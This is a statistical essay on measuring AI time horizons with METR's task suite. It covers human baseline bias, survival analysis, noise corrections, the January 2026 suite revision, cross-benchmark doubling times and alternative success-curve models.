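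METR's data are less distorted than this because METR uses estimates for tasks that nobody finished under timed conditions. But Kwa and colleagues accept that the bias exists. They are less confident in the human times for the longer tasks, where often fewer than half the baseliners succeeded, and think these times may be too low. If so, METR may be underestimating how fast AI systems improve. The spread of 0.78 also comes only from successful attempts, which leaves out the slowest people, so the true spread and the bias could both be larger.

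### Using the failed attempts

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, because they know only that these patients survived past the end of the trial. They use survival analysis to combine this partial information with data from patients whose survival times are known. When someone in a human trial works on a task for eight hours without finishing, the same methods treat the failure as evidence that the task takes this person more than eight hours.

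The method looks for the median time m that makes the whole set of results most probable. For a given m, that probability is proportional to

L(m) = f(t₁) × f(t₂) × … × S(c₁) × S(c₂) × …

Each person who finished contributes f(t), the probability density at their finishing time t. Each person who stopped contributes S(c), the probability of not having finished by the time c when they stopped. If one person finishes in 5.5 hours and four others stop at eight hours, averaging only the successes gives 5.5 hours. Survival analysis, with the spread fixed at 0.78, gives a median of about 16 hours. At that median, 19% of people would finish within eight hours, close to the one in five who did.

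Kwa wrote for METR that treating failures this way would increase the measured task lengths. METR's concern about irrelevant failures applies here too. Survival analysis assumes that people who stop early had the same prospects as those who carry on. The estimate will be too short if people quit because they are hopelessly stuck, but it may be about right if they quit because another task pays better, provided they were no slower than the rest.

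The analysis also assumes that everyone who failed would succeed with more time. Suppose instead that 30% of people can solve a problem, with a median time of four hours, and the other 70% never will. About 24% of people then finish within the eight-hour limit. From this share alone, the analysis would put the median for everyone at about 14 hours, although there is no such median because more than half would never finish. Completion times can help reveal this error. The finishers average about three hours here, but would average about five if everyone could finish and the median were 14 hours. With dozens of attempts, evaluators could estimate the share of people who would never finish by fitting a cure model, a method from medical statistics. With three or four attempts per task, they couldn't distinguish the two cases.

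If nobody finishes, the method gives no finite time, because a longer median always makes the failures more probable. Evaluators can still calculate a lower limit. Five failures at eight hours rule out a median below about nine hours with 95% confidence, again assuming a spread of 0.78. Fifty failures at eight hours raise this limit to about 27 hours but take 400 hours of work. Longer attempts use those hours better, since five failures at 80 hours would raise the limit to 88 hours. For a problem beyond human ability, the limit would keep rising as evaluators added more or longer attempts.

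### Other ways to rate a hard task

The usual substitute for a measured time is an expert's estimate. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) mixes the two in a way typical of benchmark developers. It timed at least three people on most of its search and coding tasks and found good agreement between them, with a coefficient of 0.83 where 1 is perfect. For its hardest coding problems, it used published estimates because timing people would have cost too much.

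Estimates of how long a task takes can be badly wrong even for easy tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to public code, sorts its tasks by how long annotators thought an engineer would need after a few hours with the code. Kwa and colleagues timed their own baseliners on four tasks rated at under 15 minutes, which took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks rated at one to four hours took two to three hours, as predicted. The baseliners were new to the code, which explains part of the gap. But an error that affects short tasks more than long ones also changes the trend in time horizons. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the annotations may be part of the reason.

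Estimates for long tasks are harder to check. A contributor complains in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR's data put the easy version of their task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. Random errors like this partly cancel out over a large suite, but consistent errors in one direction don't. Kwa reports his colleague Tom Cunningham's warning that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if its estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low.

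Evaluators could instead rate each task by the share of people who solve it within a fixed time. This uses every attempt and doesn't require guessing what people would do with more time. It works best for short tasks, because measuring a low success rate takes many attempts. If one person in 100 can solve a problem, there is a 37% chance that a group of 100 contains nobody who can. The 2,893 attempts for *ARC-AGI-3* took 428 hours, which is only enough time for 13 full attempts at a 32-hour task. The share also depends on who takes part, and it is zero for every task beyond human ability, so it can't show which of those tasks are harder.

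Another option is to use the best person's result. This is the natural choice for finding the limit of human ability, because a leading specialist may easily do a task that an average professional fails. But the best result depends on how many people try. With a spread of 0.78, the fastest of five people typically takes about 40% of the median time, and the fastest of 50 about 17%. A famous problem that thousands have attempted would therefore seem easier than an equally hard one that few have tried. Giving every task to panels of the same size reduces this problem, although the best person in one field is rarely the best in another. Kwa and colleagues reran their analysis with the best time on each task, and then with the worst, and their results changed little. They could do this only for tasks with at least two baselines.

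Some projects are too large or too varied for one person, but a team could complete them. Using team times would extend the scale well beyond what any individual could finish, and some companies already have these times in their records. But they are hard to convert into one person's time. If ten people each work 2,000 hours on a project, some of the 20,000 hours go on meetings that a single worker wouldn't need, but a single worker would have to learn the other nine people's specialities. Some of the work can also be split into pieces that people do in parallel, which METR tries to exclude from its long tasks. Company records also bring back the bias from averaging only successes, because abandoned projects have no completion time.

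For tasks that at least some people finish, survival analysis on all attempts seems the best choice, with the share of successes reported next to the estimated time. Readers would then see whether a 16-hour rating comes from five people who finished or from one who finished and four who stopped. For tasks that nobody has finished, expert estimates are the only way to get a number of hours, and nobody can check them.

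### How much error the human times contain

In its March note, METR measured the noise in its human times by comparing successful attempts by different people at the same task, and by comparing estimates with the times that people later took. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the true length, and 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. A task that truly takes 10 hours could easily get a rating of 4 or 25 hours. Averages of four successful attempts should be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length 80% of the time. The figure for estimates comes from tasks that somebody finished, and estimates for tasks that nobody has finished could be worse.

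Random errors in task lengths widen the error bars and also bias the longest ratings upward. The tasks with the longest ratings are disproportionately ones that someone overestimated, so their true lengths are probably shorter. Suppose the true lengths in a suite centre on one hour, with two thirds of them between 8 minutes and 7.4 hours, and every rating is an estimate with the error that METR measured. The best guess for the true length of a task rated at 20 hours is then only about 10 hours, because the suite contains many more 10-hour tasks that people might overestimate than 40-hour tasks that they might underestimate.

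This works in the opposite direction to the bias from averaging successes, and nobody knows which is larger. They mostly affect different tasks, because averaging successes shortens the measured times of tasks that many people fail, while noise is greatest for tasks whose times are only estimated. Most of METR's longest tasks have only estimates, and the horizons of the newest systems depend heavily on those tasks, so the noise may matter more for these systems.

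To correct for noise, METR used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"). It added more random error to the task lengths, creating 200 datasets at each level of noise, and recalculated the horizons. METR then used the rate at which an AI system's horizon rose with noise to extrapolate back to the horizon with no noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon fell 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes. The correction made little difference for models before Claude Opus 4.5, because most of the tasks that determined their horizons were much shorter than the longest ones in the suite.

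The correction is very uncertain. When METR added as much noise as it thinks the data already contain, the effect on Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from nothing to an increase of 150%. METR can't rule out a true reduction anywhere between 0 and 60%, and the size of the correction also depends on the formula for the success curve. As a simpler check, METR counted every task rated above eight hours as eight hours. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by only 10 to 15%, so a few tasks whose lengths were greatly overestimated can't account for most of the length of those horizons.

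### Comparing AI systems with the people who failed

METR's human data also show how often people succeed, and *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses this to define a different time horizon. The essay argues that the 50% threshold is unrelated to human performance. If people succeed on far fewer than half of the hardest tasks, an AI system could outperform them and still fall short of the threshold. The essay therefore fits a success curve to the human attempts, including the failures, and defines a system's horizon as the task length at which its curve crosses the human one. The system is more reliable than METR's baseliners on tasks shorter than this, and less reliable on longer ones.

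The human curve has a 50% horizon of 98 minutes. It falls to 22% at 16 hours and about 3% at one month, if a month is about 720 hours, day and night. METR counts a month as 167 working hours, for which the curve gives about 7%. Both monthly figures are extrapolations far beyond the longest task that anyone attempted.

With h and b for the AI system's 50% horizon and steepness, and H and B for those of people, the curves cross at a task length t given by

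ln t = (b × ln h − B × ln H) / (b − B)

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a steepness of about 0.84, compared with 98 minutes and 0.56 for people. The curves cross at about 4.5 hours, where both succeed on roughly 36% of tasks. GPT-5 did better than people on tasks shorter than this, but its success rate fell faster as tasks got longer. Horizons measured by the crossing point doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

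The essay's result for Claude Opus 4.5 shows how unstable the measure is. The model's 50% horizon was under five hours, but its curve was almost exactly as steep as the human one. As a result, b − B was close to zero and the crossing was at 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. Doubling the small gap in steepness, with the rest of the formula unchanged, would have moved the crossing to about 15 months. At such lengths both curves are close to zero, so the crossing has no practical meaning.

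The essay also used a stronger human baseline, in which better-motivated people succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%. This lowered Opus 4.5's horizon to 35.9 minutes, slightly behind GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 39.4 minutes. On the measured human curve, Opus 4.5 was far ahead of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a horizon of 440 minutes.

A stronger human baseline is quite plausible. Kwa and colleagues expected a human horizon of around eight hours because they paid people for up to eight hours per task, and they attribute the much lower result to the incentive to give up. The 22% figure is for tasks twice as long as the time METR paid for. Estimating human times from successes alone adds another error, because a 20-hour task recorded as 5.5 hours is plotted at the wrong length on both curves. This can change where the curves cross, though not who did better on that task.

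The essay is right that a fixed 50% threshold can't show whether an AI system is better than people, but METR's human data can't show this for long tasks either. The figure of 444 billion minutes is mostly a result of two slopes being similar, and one of those slopes depends on how METR paid its baseliners. The essay draws much the same conclusion and calls for better baselines. Its forecast of when AI systems will overtake people at every task length is less sensitive to the baseline. The date moves from September 2026 with the measured baseline to April 2027 if people could do 80% of 16-hour tasks. However, the forecast assumes a trend in which the horizon becomes infinite.

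Human success rates are therefore of little use without the conditions under which people were tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state how much time people had and what resources they could use. For full credit, developers must also describe how they motivated people and how long a typical question took. The failed human attempts in METR's data would be easier to interpret if each one also included the person's reason for stopping.

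### The cost of better baselines

Two baselines for each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, 3,200 hours would cost $160,000, but specialists may charge several times that rate, and 3,200 hours is enough only if every attempt succeeds. On the human curve in the essay, only about 16% of attempts at 32-hour tasks would succeed, so two successes per task would require about 630 attempts. If all of them lasted the full 32 hours, they would take about 20,000 hours and cost a million dollars even at the minimum rate. Paying people for every hour they spend on a task, with a large bonus for finishing, should reduce the number of failures by removing most of the reason to give up early, but it would also cost money.

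People who will work for 32 hours without AI assistance may also become hard to find. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can build AI agents, had two people attempt each task with a soft limit of four hours and let them use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Some of METR's RE-Bench participants also had access to AI tools. This matches how people now work, but as the tools improve, the same task takes a person less time, so an AI system with unchanged ability would seem to have a shorter time horizon each year. Comparing time horizons across several years requires timing people who work unaided or who all use the same fixed set of tools.

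Evaluators who can't pay for baselines on every long task could have experts estimate how long each one takes, then time people on a random sample and use the results to correct the other estimates. With fifty tasks, they might draw ten and collect two successful attempts on each. This would take 640 hours if nobody failed, a fifth of the full programme. Given the noise that METR measured, evaluators could use ten tasks to measure a consistent error in the experts' estimates to within a factor of about 1.5, or about 2 with 95% confidence. The draw has to be random because evaluators who choose the tasks will tend to pick those that people are most likely to finish. If nobody finishes some of the ten, the evaluators should keep those tasks in the analysis and treat the time people spent on them as a lower limit. Replacing them with easier tasks would bring back the bias from counting only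 successes.

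## What happens to the trend when the tasks change

Adding harder tasks to a suite can change the trend as well as extend it. Time Horizon 1.1, METR's January 2026 revision, is the closest thing to an experiment on this, because METR changed its tasks and then re-estimated the horizons of AI systems it had already measured.

### The revision of January 2026

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. This took the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. All the new tasks came from HCAST, the collection of software and reasoning tasks that makes up most of the suite. They had passed METR's quality checks too late for the original study. METR generally removed or updated tasks because they had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. It also revised the human completion times for 26 tasks. In total, 102 tasks carried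 over unchanged, fewer than half of the new suite.

The doubling time fell for recent models but not for the whole period:

| Models in the trend | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 196-day figure for the whole period reuses old results. Rerunning GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold, so METR combined their old horizons with the new ones for later models. This probably makes little difference for GPT-2, because its horizon depends on tasks of a few seconds. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 66 tasks of under a minute in the new suite, as many as in the old one. But the 196-day figure isn't a second measurement of progress before 2023. The combined trend is also slightly less straight than the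 old one, because horizons fell for 2023 models and rose for 2025 models.

Switching from the first suite to the second cut the time horizon of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 by 35%, from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and that of the November 2023 version by 57%. It raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%, from 289 to 320. Opus 4.5 came out 986 days after the first GPT-4. Over that period, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on the first suite, or once every 172 days, and 6.5 times on the second, or once every 151 days.

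About four fifths of that difference comes from GPT-4, at the low end of the scale. Doublings depend on ratios, so taking two minutes off GPT-4's horizon changed the growth rate far more than adding half an hour to Opus 4.5's. METR had added long tasks to measure the newest models better, and those tasks did narrow the interval for Opus 4.5. Its upper end fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

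GPT-4's horizon is in a range where it is hard to estimate. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a slightly lower success rate there can move the 50% point a long way. The horizon is also just above one minute, the task length at which METR's suite switches from one source of tasks to another and Kwa and colleagues saw success rates jump. Kwa and colleagues had expected the choice of tasks to move all horizons together, but in the revision the horizons of old and new models moved in opposite directions.

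### Which change moved the trend

Besides adding and correcting tasks, METR estimated horizons for fewer models and switched its evaluation software from Vivaria, which it had built, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. It tested only the software change separately, by running three models on both task suites with both programs. The last column gives the doubling time implied by the horizons of GPT-4o and o3, which OpenAI released 338 days apart.

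| Tasks and software | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | Doubling time, GPT-4o to o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks, Vivaria | 9.2 min | 56 min | 94 min | 101 days |
| Old tasks, Inspect | 6.0 min | 59 min | 78 min | 91 days |
| New tasks, Vivaria | 6 min | 56 min | 116 min | 79 days |
| New tasks, Inspect | 5 min | 57 min | 119 min | 74 days |

Changing only the tasks shortens the doubling time by about 20 days with either software, while changing only the software shortens it by 5 to 10 days. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, but this fits METR's judgement that the software explains a relatively small share of the changes. The software can't explain any of the fall in the March 2023 GPT-4's result, because METR ran that model on the new tasks with Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew it.

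The smaller set of models doesn't seem to be the cause either. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and the number of state-of-the-art models fell from 17 to 11. Its table of changes lists horizons on both suites for seven models released since 2023. A straight line fitted to those seven gives a doubling time of about 174 days with the old horizons and 138 with the new ones. That is a 21% fall, the same as in METR's own figures for the period, even though both lines use the same models.

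The remaining possible causes are the new tasks and the corrections to old ones, and METR did not separate their effects. Corrections can lengthen or shorten horizons, since repairing a faulty scoring program may turn a strong model's failure into a success, while closing a loophole takes successes away. METR has published the results on both suites, so other researchers could measure the effect of the corrections by refitting the trend on the 155 tasks that both contain, first with the old versions and then with the corrected ones. The rest of the change would then come from the 73 new tasks.

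METR says the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. That difference could explain the pattern in the results. If the new tasks that take a few minutes were harder for AI systems than the old ones, and the new tasks that take several hours were easier, GPT-4's estimate would fall and GPT-5's would rise.

METR points out that the new doubling time since 2023 lies within the first suite's interval of 129 to 211 days, but at 131 days it is very close to the lower end. METR notes that the interval describes what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas about two thirds of the new suite's tasks came from the old one. Replacing part of the suite therefore moved the estimate almost to the edge of an interval meant to cover replacing all of it. This could be chance, or a systematic difference between the old and new tasks that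 resampling the old ones can't reveal.

The revision also made the suite rely more on estimated human times. In the first study, METR had no successful baseline for 21 of the 104 tasks longer than a minute, so 20% of the times were estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that 96 of the 162 such tasks in the new suite have measured times, which leaves 41% with estimates.

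Changing the tasks can affect conclusions other than the trend. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, used repeated runs to test whether an AI system's risk of failing, per minute of human time, falls as a task goes on. Results from the first suite were evidence against a falling risk for all five leading models, under assumptions that can't be verified from the data. With the second suite, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

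Both versions of METR's task suite show a speed-up since 2024, with a doubling time of 109 days on the first and 89 days on the revised one. The essay *METR Time Horizons* says the revision confirms a much faster trend since 2024, with horizons growing about tenfold a year instead of threefold. The essay allows that this could be an artefact of METR's choice of tasks, and checks it against the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. The index is good evidence of a speed-up, but we can't use it to determine whether 109 or 89 days is closer to the truth.

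The difference matters for forecasts. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that task length has doubled about every three months since 2024, and extrapolates this trend to suggest that AI systems could complete tasks several months long by mid-2028. Between Opus 4.5 and mid-2028, a doubling time of 89 days gives almost 11 doublings and one of 109 days gives almost nine, so METR's change of suite would change the forecast task length by a factor of four.

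### Other benchmarks, other slopes

Time Horizon 1.1 changed only part of one suite. Researchers have also calculated horizons from entirely different tasks, including SWE-bench Verified, where the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with METR's figure of 143 days. Kwa and colleagues suspected errors in the benchmark's human completion times.

Only a large error in the annotators' ratings would explain the whole gap. The SWE-bench trend covers 14 months, from late 2023 through 2024, which is six doublings at 70 days each. If the annotators rated the tasks that weak models could do at a quarter of their true length, but got the harder tasks right, the weak models' horizons would start two doublings too low, and the corrected doubling time would be 105 days. To reach about 140 days, the annotators would have to have rated the easier tasks at an eighth of their true length. That isn't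 impossible, given how long METR's contractors took on some of the easiest tasks, but METR timed only a few of those.

Another possible reason is where the tasks lie on the scale. *BRIDGE* (2026), which predicts how long tasks take humans from how well AI models perform on them, puts most SWE-bench Verified tasks between one minute and one hour, centred on 4 to 15 minutes. This range overlaps with the nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found. If SWE-bench is also nearly flat there, a modest improvement would move a model's horizon quickly through that range, and the doubling time would lengthen once horizons reached several hours.

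METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, applied the method to nine existing benchmarks and added data on Tesla's self-driving software. The results varied more in level than in growth:

| Domain | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
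| Self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Video questions | Over an hour, but not meaningful | Not calculated |

METR discarded the video results because a video's length hardly predicted whether a model would answer correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 82% on videos of under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those two scores gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but a longer video doesn't necessarily require more reasoning, and a person with a video player could skip most of it. METR excludes a benchmark if, for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. On METR's own suite, doubling the length raises those odds by about 82% on average.

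For some benchmarks, METR had only an overall percentage for each model, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon and the steepness of the success curve. It assumed the average steepness from its own suite and found the horizon that would produce each model's score. METR tested this shortcut on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark for which it also had separate results for easy, medium and hard problems. The true curve was much steeper than the assumed one, so the shortcut overestimated the horizons of high-scoring models and how fast horizons grew.

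### Horizons fitted to a single benchmark

With METR's assumed steepness, a horizon calculated from one benchmark can't be far from the length of that benchmark's tasks. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by 1.82, so going from a score of 50% (even odds) to 90% (odds of nine to one) takes 3.7 doublings. If all the tasks are about equally long, a model that scores 90% therefore has a horizon about 13 times their length, and one that scores 10% has a horizon about a thirteenth of their length. For scores above 90% or below 10%, a few faulty questions or lucky guesses can change the result greatly.

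On OSWorld, for example, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, people took a median of 112 seconds per task, according to the research institute Epoch AI. If every task took that long, scores between 10% and 90% would correspond to horizons from 9 seconds to 24 minutes, so OSWorld could never have produced a reliable horizon of several hours. In early 2025, though, its short horizon reflected a real weakness, because the best systems scored only a little over 40%, while systems of the same generation succeeded on many programming tasks that took people an hour.

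*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted METR-style horizons to Project Euler, a collection of math problems meant to be solved by programming. It found the horizons useful for ranking models, but described them as benchmark-specific summaries that depend on the human baseline, the kind of task and the attempts available for each model.

A doubling time estimated from a single benchmark has a similar limitation. Going from 10% to 90% takes 7.3 doublings at the assumed steepness, however long the tasks are. If this takes two years, the doubling time is about 100 days. METR's range of 2 to 6 months corresponds to scores rising from 10% to 90% in roughly 15 to 44 months. A benchmark on which every model scored 0% for ten years would have no doubling time. METR acknowledges that developers may choose domains where models are about to improve, which would bias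 its study towards fast progress.

### A flatter curve and a shorter doubling time

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested models on the tasks least like METR's. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and wrote realistic examples of 6,648 text-based tasks. Experienced workers rated the answers of 41 models, and an answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. The workers also reported how long each task takes, usually between one and ten hours. These tasks are closer than METR's to a sample from a defined population, although GPT-4 first screened out those on which language models seemed unlikely to reduce the time needed by at least 10%.

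On O\*NET tasks that take people 90 minutes, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 70% by the third quarter of 2025. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a 50% horizon of less than ten minutes on METR's suite. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of O\*NET task that models complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than on METR's tasks.

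This doubling time is short because success hardly depends on length. For a given success curve,

doubling time = ln k / g

where k is the factor by which the odds of failure rise when a task becomes twice as long, and g is the yearly rise in the logarithm of the odds of success on tasks of a fixed length. In the formula for the success curve, k is 2 to the power b. For the O\*NET tasks, k is about 1.085. The rise from 60% to 70% over five quarters makes g about 0.36, so the doubling time is 0.23 years, or 2.7 months.

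When Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's data in the same way, with all models pooled, they found a slope four times as steep, which makes k about 1.38. With that k, the same rise from 60% to 70% would give a doubling time of almost 11 months. Success rates on METR's tasks actually improved more than twice as fast as that. At 143 days per doubling, if one system solves 60% of METR's tasks of a given length, a system a year later would solve about 77%, compared with 68% on the O\*NET tasks. So which set of tasks shows faster progress depends on whether we count doublings or successes.

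If the quality standard is raised so that only work better than an average employee's counts as a success, the time horizon doubles every 1.6 months, but the failure rate takes 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve. At the lowest acceptable standard, the doubling time is longer and the failure rate halves sooner, in 2.2 to 2.8 years. Mertens and colleagues warn that when the curve of success against task length is almost flat, the doubling time can be extremely short with virtually no extra automation, and they prefer to measure progress by success rates. By METR's rule for the video benchmarks, these tasks would not have a meaningful time horizon, since doubling their length raises the odds of failure by only about 8%. In roughly half of the occupational groups, success had no statistically detectable relation to task length.

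It isn't clear why the curve is so flat. METR's suite includes tasks of a few seconds that models almost always pass, but leaving out the shortest tasks barely changed the slope of METR's curve. Errors in the workers' reported times would flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the difference. METR's estimates of task length are typically wrong by only about a factor of two. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task is a more likely reason, since METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers and theirs often don't. The format may also contribute. Each prompt contained all the information a model needed, and answers were limited to 700 words, which may remove much of the work that makes a task take a day.

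### Level, slope and exponential form

The level of the time horizon changes when the tasks change. Epoch AI cites a calculation that would have given chess programs of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days, although it relies on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to human time. Even when the tasks stay the same, the level depends on the human times used. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a consistent error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would change METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3.

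Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. An error that multiplies all human times by the same factor also changes every horizon by that factor, so the slope stays the same. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. This bias could change the slope, but it can't be tested with the available data.

The slope of the trend depends more on some changes of task than on others. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messier than a test, such as an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves. The January revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, and the doubling time on SWE-bench Verified is half METR's figure for 2024 models. Across the domains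 in METR's study, doubling times range from about two to 20 months. Evaluators who add harder tasks of the same kind might therefore expect the slope to change by tens of percent, but the change could be much larger if they add a different kind of work.

The trend may have yet another slope for work inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary on data from OpenAI and Google, reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's trend would predict. Four months at one company is weak evidence, and staff may hand over harder work as the systems improve, which would hide some of the progress. But slower growth on such work is plausible. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and is harder to apply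 where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

Exponential growth is the most robust of the three. METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, and the trend on SWE-bench Verified is exponential too. But this finding is weaker than it sounds, because in METR's formula a horizon grows exponentially whenever the log odds of success on a fixed task rise steadily. A score whose log odds rise steadily follows an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, so finding exponential growth on ten separate benchmarks is much the same as finding ten S-shaped curves. We can't predict from it how long scores on the next, harder benchmark will take to start rising.

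Only a suite with a wide range of difficulty can test whether exponential growth is sustained, and METR's trend, which runs from two seconds to several hours, is better evidence of this than any single benchmark. But a wide suite combines tasks from several sources, and its slope depends on how difficulty changes between sources. Evaluators who add harder tasks can measure this effect by running the same older and newer systems on all the tasks, then publishing the trend for the old tasks, the new tasks and both together. The old and new tasks would have to overlap in length, because few systems would have measurable horizons on both a suite of one-hour tasks and a suite of 100-hour tasks.

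## Refitting the same results with other statistical models

The time horizon depends on the formula that converts successes and failures into hours, even when the tasks and results stay the same. METR tried eleven alternatives to its own formula in March 2026, and two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested a more flexible one in October. Other researchers place AI systems on a scale derived only from their test results, without considering how long the tasks take humans.

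### Failures on very easy tasks

METR's standard method chooses the success curve that makes the observed results most probable. A failure therefore counts heavily against a curve that gave it a very low probability. Suppose an AI system makes 100 attempts at very short tasks and fails twice. A steep curve might predict one failure in 1,000 attempts, while a flatter curve might predict one in 50. The flatter curve makes these results about 60 times more probable, so the method can choose it even if it fits the longer tasks slightly worse.

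A flatter curve also crosses 50% success at a longer task length. If the system solves 66% of four-hour tasks, a curve through that point with a steepness of 0.95 crosses 50% at about 8 hours, while one with a steepness of 0.6 crosses at about 12. Results on 50-hour tasks would show which curve is more accurate, because the steeper curve predicts 15% success and the flatter one 30%. But METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

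In its March note, METR measured this effect by altering Claude Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every attempt at tasks of under 15 minutes. This improved the record but lowered the 50% horizon from about 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. These figures imply that the curve's steepness rose from about 0.6 to about 0.95. The original curve predicts that Opus 4.6 fails one in 50 one-minute tasks, and the new curve predicts one in 400. The change barely affected other models' 50% horizons, probably because Opus 4.6's horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

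Repairing faulty scoring programs would remove only some of these failures. METR cites research in which people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time, and AI systems also seem to fail them occasionally. As horizons grow, the standard formula predicts fewer and fewer failures on easy tasks. A suite with a wider range of difficulty therefore needs a formula that allows for occasional failures on easy tasks, as well as tasks well above the horizon to constrain the far end of the curve.

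### Eleven alternative curves

One of METR's alternatives multiplies every predicted probability by 0.995, so that a system is predicted to fail even the easiest task once in 200 attempts. Another is a Cauchy curve, which approaches 100% much more slowly than the logistic curve. For a task far enough below the 50% point that the logistic curve predicts one failure in 400 attempts, the Cauchy curve predicts one in 19. A Weibull curve, borrowed from survival analysis, treats a system's failure like a death during the task. Several other methods smooth the observed success rates without fitting a formula.

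For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 35%, and some doubled the 80% horizons. The 50% horizons generally stayed within METR's confidence intervals.

The table gives Opus 4.6's 50% horizon for four of the curves. METR reports the last three only after correcting for noise in the human times, so their values here were calculated by reversing that correction with the percentage changes in the note.

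| Curve | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12.0 hours | 7.2 hours |
| Logistic with a minimum failure rate | 11.2 hours | 7.0 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Logistic with one slope for all systems | 8.4 hours | 5.8 hours |

Leaving out the 34 public tasks lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 30 to 40% with every curve METR uses. Switching between curves changes it by no more than that. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10% without those tasks. On one of the RE-Bench problems behind the drop for Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 failed every attempt and Opus 4.6 passed every attempt. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. After the noise correction, the four curves agree more closely, giving horizons of 6.8 to 7.9 hours on all tasks.

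None of METR's curves account for failed human attempts. When ErnestScribbler included them, horizons rose by 28 to 47%, so making every reasonable change at once might give a figure close to METR's original.

### Choosing a curve by its predictions

A flexible curve can always closely match the data it is fitted to, so METR compared how well the curves predicted data left out of the fitting. For each pair of a model and a task family, it fitted each curve without that model's results on that family, then used the curve to predict them. It left out whole families because tasks in the same family are so similar that results on some would make results on the others easy to predict.

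The logistic curve with one shared slope predicted best, both by squared error and by the probability it gave to the actual results. METR had first tried pulling each model's slope towards the average, and the predictions kept improving as it pulled harder, until all the slopes were equal. Fitting a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information. But the standard curve and several others predicted almost as well, so this test is weak evidence that Opus 4.6's horizon is 8 hours rather than 12.

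A shared slope also helps when a suite has few long tasks, because the best system's failures on easy tasks can't flatten its own curve much. All the systems together determine the slope, and most of them have horizons with plenty of tasks on both sides. But sharing a slope means assuming that success declines equally fast around a one-minute horizon and a 100-hour one. Evaluators could check this only with enough tasks above the best systems' horizons.

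The regularisation mistake that METR corrected in March also concerned slopes. METR's software had penalised each curve in proportion to the square of its slope, which pulled every slope towards zero. The flatter curves raised the 50% horizons of strong models, which lie near the suite's longest tasks, and tended to lower those of weak models, which lie near its shortest. This made progress from weak to strong models look faster than it was. METR's later result suggests that a penalty pulling slopes towards their average instead would have improved the estimates.

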